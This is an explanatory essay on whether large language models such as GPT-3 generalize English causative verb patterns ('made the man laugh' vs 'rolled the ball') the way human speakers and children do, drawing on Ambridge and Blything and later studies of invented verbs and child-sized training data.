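# What Ben Ambridge's Argument Implies About Whether Language Models Generalize Like Humans

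## What did Ambridge and Blything find when they compared GPT-3 with human speakers?

A large language model is a computer program trained to predict text. During training, it receives the start of a passage, assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and then adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. After "She poured the milk into the", a trained model gives "cup" a high probability and "although" almost none. Models trained this way write grammatical English without being given rules of grammar, and linguists disagree about what that implies for how people learn a language. Ambridge and Blything (2024) take one of the boldest positions in that dispute in *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*.

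Ben Ambridge is a professor of psychology at the University of Manchester who studies how children learn the grammar of their first language. Much of his work is about how children come to avoid sentences that nobody has told them are wrong.

### The causative puzzle

English speakers say both "The ball rolled" and "Someone rolled the ball". They say "The man laughed", but "Someone laughed the man" sounds wrong to them, so they say "Someone made the man laugh". Linguists call the pattern in "Someone rolled the ball" the transitive causative, and the pattern with "make" the periphrastic causative. "Break", "move" and "spin" behave like "roll", while "cry", "fall" and "disappear" behave like "laugh". Other verbs, such as "cut" and "sew", sound odd with "make", as in "The boy made the thread cut".

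Children cannot rely only on repeating what they have heard, so they extend the transitive pattern to new verbs. Sometimes they extend it too far and produce sentences like "Mom laughed the baby", but they later stop. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) point out in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* that caregivers rarely correct grammatical errors systematically. Children also can't conclude that "laughed the baby" is wrong just because they have never heard it, since there are countless good sentences they have never heard either.

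The judgments also come in degrees. "Someone made the truck break" sounds worse than "Someone broke the truck", but not nearly as bad as "Someone laughed the man". A full account of what speakers know would have to predict how bad each verb sounds in each kind of sentence.

### Preemption and entrenchment

One explanation is statistical preemption, which the linguist Adele Goldberg has developed in most detail. Her approach treats grammar as a stock of constructions, learned pairings of a sentence pattern with a meaning. Suppose a child keeps hearing "made the baby laugh" in situations where "laughed the baby" would have conveyed the same thing. Each such occasion is a small piece of evidence that English speakers don't use the shorter form. Ambridge and Blything take over Goldberg's formula for the strength of this evidence. For two competing constructions A and B and a particular verb,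 construction B preempts construction A with the probability

$$P(\text{B} \mid \text{a context at least as suitable for A, and the verb})$$

Here A is the transitive causative and B is the periphrastic one. Researchers can't count suitable contexts directly, so they use the verb's total number of uses in either causative instead. For example, if a verb appeared 95 times with "make" and 5 times in the transitive, the probability would be 95/(95 + 5) = 0.95. The higher this probability, the worse the transitive should sound.

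Real counts are harder to interpret. *The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure* (Ambridge, Maitreyee and colleagues, 2020) reports no transitive causatives for "giggle" and seven uses with "make", so the formula gives 1.00 on the basis of only seven sentences. The transitive causative is also roughly 100 times as common in English as the periphrastic one, so a verb that splits evenly between them is strongly biased toward "make". The 2020 study corrects for this with a chi-square statistic, which compares each verb's split with the split for all the other verbs in the set.

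Entrenchment is a rival explanation in which every use of the verb counts, whatever the pattern. The learner in effect reasons that "laugh" is common, so if people used it transitively, an example would have come up by now. In 26 million words of recorded conversation between children and caregivers, Wang and colleagues counted 1,781 uses of "laugh" as a verb, 99 of them periphrastic causatives with "make" or a similar verb. All 1,781 uses count as evidence under entrenchment, but only those 99 count under preemption.

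Because the measures of preemption and entrenchment tend to rise and fall together, Ambridge and colleagues could not separate their effects on human ratings in 2020. Experiments with artificial languages allow a cleaner test because the researcher controls everything the learner hears. A 2025 article listed in Ambridge's *Publications*, with Samara as first author, concludes from such experiments that learners rely on preemption, not entrenchment.

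### The test

The human ratings came from the 2020 study, in which 48 adult students in Liverpool rated English sentences built from 60 verbs, with one transitive and one periphrastic causative for each verb. Each student rated half of the 120 sentences, so each sentence received about 24 ratings. The procedure was a game designed for children, who also took part. A toy dog produced each sentence through a loudspeaker, and the participant placed a red or green counter on a five-point scale of sad to happy faces. Participants first practiced on seven sentences with feedback. Each sentence came with a short animation that showed, for example, a truck, then a closed curtain, then the broken truck. The curtain was there to hide the cause, because the choice between "broke the truck" and "made the truck break" depends on whether someone hit it with a hammer or just drove it too hard.

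Ambridge and Blything used text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They chose it because it was the most capable GPT-3 variant without reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its behavior. Ambridge and Blything therefore credit its knowledge of verbs almost entirely to next-word prediction, although OpenAI had also given it some simpler training in following instructions.

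The model first completed a practice session with the five-point scale. Each prompt then presented two sentences as descriptions of the same event, such as "Someone barked the dog" and "Someone made the dog bark", and the model rated how grammatically acceptable one of them was. It rated the other in a separate trial. The prompts included no animation, but they showed both sentences side by side, whereas the students judged one sentence at a time. This may have sharpened the contrast in the model's ratings. The paper reports ratings only for the paired format, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

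The main analysis gives each verb a difference score, its average rating in the transitive minus its average rating with "make". Suppose speakers give "Someone laughed the man" an average of 1.4 and "Someone made the man laugh" an average of 4.6 (both numbers invented). The score for "laugh" is 1.4 − 4.6 = −3.2, a strong preference for "make". If "roll" gets 4.8 in the transitive and 3.1 with "make", its score is +1.7. The subtraction removes any general dislike of a verb, such as when people rate both its sentences low because the word is rare. Each of the 60 verbs has one human score and one model score, and the correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores agree.

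| Ratings compared | Correlation (r) | 95% interval | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference scores | 0.92 | 0.87 to 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Transitive causatives, raw | 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Periphrastic causatives, raw | 0.84 | 0.75 to 0.90 | 0.65 |

### What a correlation of 0.92 means

A correlation of 1 would mean that the 60 points fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relation. Squaring 0.92 gives about 0.85, so the model's scores account for roughly 85% of the variation between verbs in the human scores, which is a very good fit by the standards of psychology. Kendall's tau compares only rank order. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.80 means that for two verbs picked at random, the model's scores and the students' scores match about nine times in ten on which verb leans further toward "make".

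The correlation of 0.92 does not mean that the model was right about 92% of the verbs, or that its ratings matched the students' ratings. If the model had halved every human preference, the correlation would still have been perfect. The human scores are also averages, which smooth out the quirks of individual raters. The paper gives no figure for how well one half of the students predicts the other half, so it is hard to tell how close 0.92 comes to the best possible result.

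The choice of verbs also affects the correlation. Ambridge and colleagues chose a fairly even mix of verbs that work better with "make", verbs that work better in the transitive and verbs that work well in either. This spread is right for their purposes, but it makes a high correlation easier to reach, because a model can achieve much of it just by distinguishing verbs like "laugh" from verbs like "cut". Ranking "laugh" against "cry" and "giggle" is harder, and the overall correlation doesn't measure that ability separately.

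Ambridge and Blything suggest in a footnote that a model's judgments may already be a better standard than those of 48 Liverpool students, because they distill the usage of millions of people. This suggestion fits poorly with the rest of the paper, because if the model's judgments are the standard, a mismatch with human raters no longer counts against the model, and the correlation no longer tests it.

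### The case against verbal theories

The paper's broader criticism is of verbal theories, Ambridge and Blything's term for theories stated in words rather than as working programs. Many grammatical theories give each verb a mental dictionary entry that lists the patterns it allows, such as whether it can take an object, as "roll" can and "laugh" can't. Ambridge and Blything grant that such theories get the broad facts right and could in principle accommodate degrees of acceptability, but they object that none is specified precisely enough to predict a numerical acceptability score for a particular sentence.

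Preemption does better in their view, because it has a formula and many studies support it. But to calculate anything with it, a researcher has to make several decisions that the theory leaves open. Different studies have applied different statistics to the counts. It is also unclear which sentences to count. "She laughed him out of town" has an object, but the object isn't what laughs. The invented verb had 95 uses with "make" and 5 transitives. If a second researcher also counts 15 sentences of the "out of town" kind, the probability drops from 0.95 to 95/115, or about 0.83, even though the language hasn't changed. "Drop" is even harder to count, since one can drop a ball, a price, one's guard, a player from the squad or a hint. Even the nouns make a difference, as people rate "The magician's spell vanished Lisa" above "The magician vanished Lisa".

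Ambridge makes the same criticism of his own earlier programs. The 2020 study used a very small network. Its inputs were the verb, a marker for whether the event involved causation, and four ratings of the verb's meaning from human volunteers. Its output was a choice between the transitive causative, the periphrastic causative and anything else. Each example of "The man boiled the water" strengthened the link from "boil" plus causation to the transitive, at the expense of the link to "make". Although the program never received acceptability ratings, its preferences correlated with human difference scores at about 0.75, or about 0.50 for verbs left out of its training. But the researchers had built in both constructions and the relevant aspects of meaning, and for English they had hand-checked samples of sentences to get the counts. They did none of this for text-davinci-002, and its correlation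 was higher.

The argument about hand-work is convincing, but Ambridge's own data show a weaker contrast in predictive success than the paper's title suggests. One old theory, stated in words, holds that a verb takes the transitive causative when the causing and the caused event are really one event (breaking a truck), and needs "make" when they are separate (telling a joke that makes someone laugh). Ambridge and colleagues had 20 further adults per language rate each verb's event for this property. The English speakers' ratings correlated at 0.82 with the difference scores of English-speaking adults, and the Japanese speakers' ratings correlated slightly better with the same scores, at 0.85. So a single number per verb, which follows fairly directly from the theory, accounts for about 70% of the variation, against 85% for GPT-3. GPT-3 still has one advantage, since no one had to ask people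 what the verbs mean before it could make a prediction.

Ambridge and Blything limit their claim to the sentence patterns that verbs allow, which is their area of expertise, though they see no reason to think it exceptional. They concede that the model was trained on far more language than any child hears. They also include a small test with invented verbs, and they claim that the model is itself a theory of language. The linguist Stefan Müller (2025) rejects that last claim in *Large Language Models*.

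### An old model, since withdrawn

Nobody can now repeat the original test, which used text-davinci-002. OpenAI scheduled that model to shut down on January 4, 2024, six months before the paper came out, according to a company email reproduced in *PSA*, a post on its developer forum. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 60-verb comparison on a later model.

The closest thing to a replication is *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* by Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026). They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a word, rather than asking the models for ratings. For each verb, they subtracted the average surprisal of the more usual sentence from that of the less usual one. Across 24 causative verbs that 108 people had rated, the correlation with human judgments ranged from 0.54 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.78 for the largest LLaMA-2,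 among the six models for which they list it. These figures are lower than the original 0.92, but the verbs, raters and measure all differ, so they neither confirm nor undercut the original result. One reason for caution is that the paper labels the causative ratings with one pair of researchers' names but cites a different team for them. Wang and colleagues also object to its measure of preemption, because the gap between two sentences can widen merely because the "make" sentence has become more probable. Their objection concerns the cause of the pattern and does not affect the correlations with human ratings.

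Work on other parts of grammar suggests that the 0.92 is not a general score for GPT-3. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), text-davinci-002 performed near chance on a different set of grammaticality questions when given the exact prompt that people had seen, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outperformed the human participants. Those questions called for a yes or no, without a paired sentence for comparison, which may partly explain why text-davinci-002 did worse on them. Later models can still be asked for ratings on a scale. *For GPT-4 as with Humans* (2025) collected ratings from 1 to 7 from GPT-4 for questions and other sentences in which a phrase stands far from its usual place. A current chat model would probably do at least as well on the 60 verbs as text-davinci-002 did. But it would also have had extensive training on human feedback,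 which Ambridge and Blything chose their model to avoid, so a high score would be weaker evidence of what next-word prediction can achieve alone.

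## Has the model learned a humanlike generalization or only the statistics of familiar verbs?

All 60 verbs in the GPT-3 comparison are ordinary English words that appeared many times in the model's training text. The model could therefore have reached its 0.92 correlation with the students' ratings in two ways. It could have learned a generalization, such as that verbs for involuntary reactions like laughing and crying go with "make", and applied it to each verb. Or it could have learned separately for each verb which phrasing appears in English text, for example that "made the man laugh" does and "laughed the man" doesn't. Both explanations predict much the same ratings for "laugh", "cry" and "giggle".

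Invented verbs can help distinguish a humanlike generalization from the statistics of familiar verbs. A model has never seen a made-up verb, so it can judge the verb only by its resemblance to others. Researchers can also control what a model learns from by altering its training text, as Leong and Linzen (2026) did to study exceptions to the English passive. Errors are informative too, because a learner who only repeated familiar sentences would never produce "Mom laughed the baby".

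### What else could produce the correlation?

One dull possibility is that the verbs form a few clear clusters and the model only tells the clusters apart. Suppose there were two equal groups, one like "laugh" and one like "cut", and the model ranked the verbs within each group at random. The ordinary correlation could still be very high if the groups lay far apart, but Kendall's tau could not. Of the 1,770 possible pairs of verbs, 900 would cross the groups. The model would order all of those correctly and half of the rest, which gives a tau of about 0.51. Three equal groups would give 0.68. The actual figure was 0.80, so the model also captured some of the order within groups. It needn't have been much: with three groups, ordering about 69% of the within-group pairs as the students did would be enough. (These figures ignore ties.)

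Another possibility is that the model was trained on the answers. Ambridge's publication list links to the stimuli, data and code from the 2020 rating study, and in their abstract, Ambridge and colleagues mark "Someone laughed the man" with the asterisk that linguists use for ungrammatical sentences. OpenAI has not released GPT-3's training data, so outsiders can't check whether it included any of this material.

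Leaked ratings are unlikely to be the main explanation, though. GPT-2 came out in 2019, before the study, and even its smallest version shows a moderate correlation with human ratings of other causative sentences. Wang and colleagues trained models only on conversations between children and caregivers, and these models also favored "make" for verbs like "laugh" and the transitive for verbs like "hit", with "break" and "roll" in between. That result also rules out a general bias toward "make", at least for those models and for familiar verbs.

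### Three invented verbs

Ambridge and Blything ran their own novel verb test, which they call informal. They gave a model three made-up verbs with definitions such as laughing, falling or disappearing in a particular way, and compared sentences like "The magician [verb]ed the rabbit" and "The magician made the rabbit [verb]". OpenAI had withdrawn text-davinci-002 by then, so they used a different GPT-3 model, davinci-002. It hadn't been trained to follow instructions and couldn't easily give ratings on a scale, so they compared the sentences by surprisal instead.

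Surprisal is usually measured in bits. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a word with a probability of 1/4 has 2 bits, and each additional bit halves the probability. Researchers can measure surprisal without asking the model questions, so it works on models that have only learned to predict text. But anything that makes a word unexpected raises its surprisal, including a rare noun or an odd scene. Researchers therefore compare pairs of sentences with nearly the same words.

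Ambridge and Blything converted the surprisals into scores from 0 to 100, where 50 means no preference. The "make" sentence scored 75.47 for disappearing, 75.64 for falling and 75.49 for laughing. Read as probabilities, these scores are odds of about three to one in favor of the "make" sentence, which is the correct one.

The test's weakness is that all three invented verbs should prefer "make". The paper reports no invented verb that should allow both patterns, such as one for rolling or breaking in a particular way. A model that favored "make" with any unfamiliar verb would have produced the same results. The three scores also lie within 0.17 points of each other, which is a little suspicious. If the model were responding to the verbs' meanings, the scores for laughing, falling and disappearing would probably differ somewhat more, whereas a preference caused by the prompt's wording would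 be about the same each time.

One point in the test's favor is that transitive causatives are far more common in English than causatives with "make", so a model that knew nothing about a verb might well lean toward the transitive. But a definition in terms of laughing or falling already presents the new verb without an object, and the verb also has no object in "made the rabbit [verb]", so the model could have been following the grammar of the definition.

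The test follows Ambridge, Pine and colleagues (2008), *The effect of verb semantic class and verb frequency (entrenchment)*, in which adults and children aged 5–6 and 9–10 rated sentences with a common, a rare and an invented verb from each of three classes of meaning. All the verbs were intransitive, so the 2008 study also lacked an invented verb that should allow both patterns. Ambridge, Pine and Rowland (2011), in *Children use verb semantics to retreat from overgeneralization errors*, taught people some invented verbs that should allow both patterns and some that should not, and even the youngest children's ratings reflected the difference. Bidgood, Ambridge and colleagues (2014) found the same sensitivity to meaning with invented verbs for actions like pouring and filling, again including verbs that allow both patterns. The GPT-3 paper lacks this control, which was published 13 years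 earlier and would have taken a few more prompts to add.

### Many familiar verbs

Guo and colleagues used only real verbs, but many more of them. They tested 14 models on 120 pairings of a verb with a construction. Eighty of the pairings involved dative verbs such as "give", which allows both "gave the flowers to the teacher" and "gave the teacher the flowers". Another 20 involved causative verbs, and 20 involved locative verbs such as "pour" and "load". Each verb appeared in five pairs of sentences. The abstract reports a correlation of 0.79 with human judgments, but that figure comes from one mid-sized model, LLaMA-2 7B, on the dative verbs alone.

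Some dative verbs strongly favor one pattern. For example, people say "She donated the paintings to the museum", and "She donated the museum the paintings" sounds wrong. For such verbs, LLaMA-2 7B assigned the unusual sentence 2.41 bits more surprisal per word than the usual one, which makes each word about 5.3 times less probable on average. If both sentences were eight words long, the unusual one would be more than 600,000 times less probable. For verbs like "give", the gap was only 0.33 bits per word, or a factor of about 1.26.

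Memorized word strings don't explain this well. A simple model based on counts of sequences of up to five words reached a correlation of only 0.41 on the same comparison. So the large models combine information from different sentences with the same verb, and what they have learned about "donate" carries over to sentences about new gifts and museums. This is a real generalization, but only from old sentences to new ones with the same verb.

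Guo and colleagues also trained the smallest GPT-2 further, on 5,000 sentences per condition. When they tripled how often ten dative verbs appeared in their usual form, the gap between the usual and the unusual form widened by 0.73 bits per word. It narrowed by 0.43 bits when they made the two forms equally frequent, and by 0.29 bits when they tripled the unusual form. For verbs outside the target set, the gap barely changed (0.02 bits). Guo and colleagues count this as support for preemption, which is supposed to work verb by verb. But new evidence about ten verbs also had almost no effect on how the model treated similar ones, as one would expect if it had mostly learned the statistics of individual verbs.

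Wang and colleagues add that further training can't show how the model first acquired its preferences, since it already had them. They also applied the same gap measure to their own models. It seemed to show preemption for "go", "laugh" and "sneeze", but the effect disappeared when they looked at the transitive sentence alone.

Some of the errors that Guo and colleagues list also suggest that the model relies on the statistics of individual verbs. People have almost no preference between the two dative patterns for "cable" and "telegraph", but LLaMA-2 7B showed gaps of 1.82 and 1.74 bits. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the verbs' old-fashioned register, which skews how they appear in text. A person who rarely comes across "cable" as a verb can still treat it like "send", but the model seems to have relied on the skewed examples.

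The paper cites a study of attention as the source of its causative ratings, but the correct source is almost certainly Robenalt and Goldberg (2015), a study of statistical preemption. More worryingly, the paper reports results for "weakly preempted" causative and locative verbs in all 14 models, but its list of stimuli contains no such verbs. The broad pattern for familiar verbs is probably right, because other researchers find it too, but it is safer not to rely on the exact figures until someone reruns the code.

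### The same sentences with invented words

*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on real and invented words. One experiment used adjectives such as "asleep" and "afraid". English speakers say "the cat that was asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat", although "the sleeping cat" is fine. In the invented version, "asneld" replaced "asleep" and "blelming" replaced "sleeping". Most of the models had to choose whether the adjective went before or after the noun. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Boyd and Goldberg, in which people produced sentences themselves.

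Another experiment used dative verbs. Verbs of giving fit the pattern in "sold her sister the document", but verbs of hauling usually don't, so "pulled her sister the document" sounds odd. Four sentences of context introduced each invented verb as one type or the other, such as "The conveyor belt brulmed the boxes across the warehouse floor" for hauling.

The table shows how often people and two of the models chose the pattern that some words resist. In each pair, the first figure is for words that should resist the pattern ("asleep", "pull") and the second is for words that should allow it ("sleeping", "sell").

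| Pattern | Chosen by | Familiar words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective before noun | People | 20% / 78% | 62% / 88% |
| Adjective before noun | GPT-5.4 | 22.5% / 95% | 75% / 65% |
| Adjective before noun | GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% / 97.5% | 80% / 85% |
| "Sold her sister the document" | GPT-5.4 | 15% / 37.5% | 20% / 32.5% |
| "Sold her sister the document" | GPT-4o-mini | 10% / 40% | 12.5% / 35% |

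With familiar adjectives, GPT-5.4 showed the restriction at least as clearly as people did. With invented adjectives, people's gap shrank from 58 points to 26, while GPT-5.4's gap reversed. The closest of the seven models to people's 26 points reached only 7.5. When Bonial and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to classify the invented adjectives, it put 19 of the 20 "asneld" type in the restricted class and all 20 of the others in the ordinary class, but it didn't use this distinction when choosing between sentences.

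The models don't generally fail on invented words, either. In a third experiment, a few sentences introduced a "glempkit" as a container. The models then had to decide whether "he sipped the glempkit" sounded more natural than a sentence that treated an invented substance as a container. People chose the "sipped" sentence 94% of the time, Qwen3-32B 85% and GPT-5.4 75%, but some of the smaller models were close to chance.

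The verb experiment is the closest to the causative puzzle, because the verb's meaning determines the pattern and the test includes invented verbs that should allow both. The models did somewhat better here. With invented verbs, GPT-4o-mini kept three quarters of the difference it had shown with familiar verbs, and GPT-5.4 kept a little over half, which is only about five choices out of forty. The other models showed little or no difference. DeepSeek V4-Flash picked each pattern exactly 50% of the time, even with familiar verbs. A model would get that score by always choosing the same letter, because the experimenters swapped the order of the options, so its result may have nothing to do with grammar.

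Word familiarity explains most of the apparent conflict between the two 2026 studies. Guo and colleagues never tested an invented word, and the two studies broadly agree on familiar words. Their methods also differ, since Guo and colleagues measured probabilities and Bonial and colleagues mostly asked models to pick A or B. But this difference can't explain why the same model, tested the same way, stopped following the adjective restriction when the words changed.

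However, Bonial and colleagues' broader conclusion that models "do not preempt" goes further than their experiments support. Preemption in the strict sense requires the learner to repeatedly encounter a word in a competing form, and their invented words never appeared in a competing form. The experiments tested whether a restriction spreads to new members of a class. Bonial and colleagues also note that models did generalize in an earlier study by Misra and Kim, where the new verb had appeared in one of the two dative patterns.

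### What people do with new words

Samara, Wonnacott and colleagues (2025) gave human learners the stricter test by teaching artificial languages to adults and children. Ambridge is the last author of their paper, *Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment*. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, all five studies supported preemption and three found no effect of entrenchment.

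Ambridge had earlier found the opposite. In *Preemption versus Entrenchment* (2015), he and his colleagues compared ratings with the frequencies of real verbs. The results favored entrenchment for older children and adults and did not support preemption. The artificial languages are better evidence because nobody knows how often each person has heard a real verb.

A comparable test for a large model would introduce one invented verb several times with "make" and another equally often in sentences without a competing causative, then compare the two verbs in the transitive. Neither of the 2026 studies ran this test. Guo and colleagues changed the frequencies of verbs the model already knew, and Bonial and colleagues used new words but gave them no competing forms.

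### Is it a false choice?

In 2020 Ambridge proposed a "radical exemplar model" of language learning, in which speakers store the sentences they hear and handle new ones by analogy with the stored ones, without a separate stock of abstract rules. He softened this later the same year, in a reply to critics subtitled "You're all right and I've changed my mind". Ambridge and Blything now describe that proposal as only a broad sketch and a large language model as a working version of it. They explain the result with invented verbs in the same way, saying that the model treats the new laughing verb like familiar laughing verbs because it appears in similar contexts. If people do this too, then humanlike generalization consists of statistics over familiar verbs.

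In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) defend the related view that human grammar is a large network of constructions sensitive to similarity, frequency and context. In "three rest stops ago", for example, the construction makes a listener understand rest stops as a measure of time. Consistent with this view, Bidgood and colleagues found that people find overgeneralizations most acceptable with invented verbs and least acceptable with common ones. So a model's preferences aren't unlike a person's merely because they depend on frequency or weaken with new words.

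This is a good reply to anyone who expects models to follow strict rules, but it doesn't settle whether models and people draw the same analogies. If speakers work by analogy, a new verb for laughing should behave like "laugh" and a new verb for rolling should behave like "roll". Young children pass that test, but Ambridge and Blything report only their model's result for the laughing verb. The adjective results are also hard to explain with a simple account based on similarity, because GPT-5.4 could put "asneld" in the restricted class but didn't treat it like "asleep" when choosing a sentence.

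The exemplar account is also too loose to predict these outcomes. Ambridge and Blything say that a model is "storing" each sentence, or representing it in some other sense, and abstracting across sentences in whatever way improves its predictions. That description fits both a system that learned "laugh" and "cry" separately and one that linked them by meaning. The best support for a link by meaning comes from GPT-4o-mini's choices with invented dative verbs, where the context sentences indicated a meaning but contained no example of either pattern.

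## Could a model learn the same thing from as much language as a child hears?

GPT-3 learned about "laugh" and "roll" from far more text than any child could hear. In *Bigger is not always better* (2025), Wilcox, Hu and colleagues estimate that children hear 3 to 7 million words a year, so a 12-year-old has heard between 36 and 84 million. They round this up to 100 million, which many researchers now use as the upper limit for a human-sized amount of training text.

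### How large is the gap?

Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. A token is a word or part of a word and averages about three quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 11 trillion words. Dividing by 100 million gives a ratio of about 110,000. Some of the text was computer code, but in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* (2025), Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen note that over half of it appears to be natural language. Counting only half still gives a ratio of more than 50,000. Most developers of newer models don't disclose how many tokens they trained on.

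GPT-3 is the more relevant comparison, and its gap is smaller. OpenAI trained the original version on about 300 billion tokens, or 225 billion words, which is 2,250 times the 100 million. (It has not disclosed the amount for text-davinci-002.) But children learn a lot about verbs like "laugh" well before they are 12. A five-year-old who hears 5 million words a year has heard 25 million, and GPT-3 was trained on 9,000 times as many. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, put a five-year-old's total at 50 million, which would halve that ratio.

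The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics says in *Brains over Bots* (2025) that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At 3 to 7 million words a year, a person would hear 276 to 644 billion words in that time, about as much text as GPT-3 was trained on. Hearing as many words as Llama 3 was trained on would take more than 2 million years.

Wang and colleagues counted 99 causatives of the "made the baby laugh" kind for a single verb in 26 million words. At that rate, a five-year-old has heard roughly 95. If the phrase were equally common in GPT-3's training text, the model would have been trained on over 850,000.

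### What follows from the gap

The 0.92 correlation shows that a program without built-in rules of grammar can learn how people use these verbs from text alone, but not that children learn it the same way. A method that extracts very little from each example can succeed with 850,000 examples but might fail with 95. Wilcox and colleagues therefore argue that a model can count against claims about inborn knowledge only if, at a minimum, it is trained on no more examples of the pattern in question than a child would hear. They add that very large collections of text probably include linguistics textbooks, which contain the key examples with explanations.

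Ambridge and Blything accept that models might fail if they were trained on only as much language as a child hears. But they suggest, following the psychologist Steven Piantadosi, that models may need much of their data to learn about the world rather than about grammar. If so, learning grammar would take less text than the 11 trillion words used to train Llama 3.

If this suggestion is right, grammar scores should level off early while world knowledge keeps improving with more text. There is some evidence for this. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025), Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues report that some models trained on at most 100 million words did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on a standard grammar test. On a test of basic world knowledge, the small models scored below 60%, where guessing gives 50%.

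Grammar and knowledge of the world are harder to separate for causative verbs, because their grammar depends partly on how directly someone causes the event, which is a fact about the world. A model that has learned little about laughing or falling may also have trouble with the grammar of "laugh" and "fall".

### Patterns that children hardly ever hear

The linguist Roni Katzir raises a more basic objection about rules that very rarely come up in ordinary speech. English speakers accept "the book that Ann bought and that Tom reviewed", where both halves leave a gap for the book. They reject "the book that Ann bought and that Tom reviewed the film", where only the first half has a gap. Katzir assumes that children hear too few such sentences to learn the rule from examples alone. They learn it anyway, so in his view they must have biases that language models lack. A model that got these sentences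 right after reading even more text wouldn't answer his objection, because his argument is about what a learner learns from a given amount of language.

Bazin and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which small networks trained on 9.6 million words of family conversation scored barely above chance on this rule. But the failure of a few networks doesn't show that the missing bias has to be specifically grammatical, and Bazin and colleagues say explicitly that the results don't prove a need for inborn grammar. Katzir's argument also applies poorly to causatives. Ninety-five examples of "made someone laugh" is not many, but it is enough for a learner to work with. A rare verb like "giggle" is harder, and a child probably has to rely on its similarity to "laugh".

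### Models trained on a child's ration

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best model on a human-sized amount of text. The Strict track allows 100 million words and the Strict-Small track 10 million. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps both limits for the 2026 edition and adds a track that combines English, Dutch and Chinese. Models may train on the same text repeatedly, and the winner of the first competition went through its text hundreds of times. Since 2025, the organizers have capped the total number of words processed, counting repeats, at ten times the limit for the two English tracks.

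Progress has been uneven. In 2025, no entry in the Strict track beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, which the organizers had retrained as a baseline. The best version of GPT-BERT scored 43.5 overall, against 39.0 for the best new model. In Strict-Small, two new models reached 42.3, against 37.4 for the best baseline. These scores are averages over tests of grammar, world knowledge, reading times and other things, so they are not the percentage of English a model has learned.

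The 2026 figures come from the public leaderboard rather than final results. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) list a top Strict-Small score of 42.25 on September 8, for a model that their own automated research system had developed. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) describe a model that led the multilingual track when they submitted it, scoring 52.4 against 45.9 for the official baseline. The two tracks use different tests, so their scores can't be compared. Most of Qwenfant's improvement came from its training text, which had been shortened and translated by another language model trained on vastly more than 100 million words. No child gets such help, so Qwenfant is weak evidence about how much a learner can get from ordinary speech.

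The most informative measure of grammar is the score on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and a model is correct if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Random guessing would score about 50%. The first three rows below come from Bazin and colleagues, the fourth from Yang and colleagues, and the fifth from *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

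| Model or rater | Training text | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86% |
| GPT-2, retrained from scratch | 100 million words | 75% |
| Best of ten leading entries, September 2026 | 10 million words | 73% |
| Best Strict entry, May 2026 | about 100 million words | 81% |
| A single human rater | | nearly 90% |

The 2026 scores are lower than GPT-BERT's, but the models aren't necessarily worse. GPT-BERT's developers entered it before the cap on rereading, and the organizers have since rewritten the testing software. Competitors also optimize for the overall score, not for BLiMP.

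Researchers disagree about how to interpret such numbers. Wilcox and colleagues, who organized the first competition, conclude that models can learn robust generalizations from human-sized text, though not yet through mechanisms that people could plausibly use. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the models still fall short of people, and that the competition therefore doesn't support the claim that language models refute the case for inborn grammar. They name Ambridge and Blything among those who make this claim. Both readings fit the evidence, because the results depend heavily on which rules a test covers. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored only 65% on a set of the constructions that linguists usually cite in arguments for inborn grammar. It did hardly better than chance on forming questions, and training it on 50 million words didn't improve this.

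One test in the 2025 competition compared the models' past tenses for invented verbs with those that people prefer. Scores didn't change over the first 10 to 50 million words, then began to rise. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that models may move from memorizing forms to generalizing at that point, though they haven't tested that explanation. If it's right, the models start to generalize to new verbs much later than children do.

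### Has anyone tested the causative restriction?

Wang and colleagues trained models only on family conversation, and their results are the best evidence so far that a child's amount of language is enough to learn the basic contrast between verbs like "laugh" and verbs like "hit". BLiMP also includes a set of sentence pairs that contrast verbs like "break" with verbs like "appear" in the transitive, but it is one of 67 sets, so it has little effect on the average score.

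Neither test shows whether a small model can match the finer differences in the students' ratings. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have compared such a model with the ratings for the 60 verbs. The comparison would have to measure surprisal instead of repeating the original procedure. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on so little text can't reliably learn a task from instructions and examples in a prompt, so these models couldn't use the five-point scale.

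In *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024), Misra and Kim studied the same problem with dative verbs. They trained models on speech to children and then taught them an invented verb from a single sentence, such as "She pilked the ball to mommy". They measured the probability the models gave the verb in the other dative pattern, as in "pilked mommy the ball". They also systematically varied the teaching sentence, for example by replacing a noun with a pronoun. Generalization depended on whether the order of the two phrases after the verb matched their prominence in the conversation, and the first phrase mattered more.

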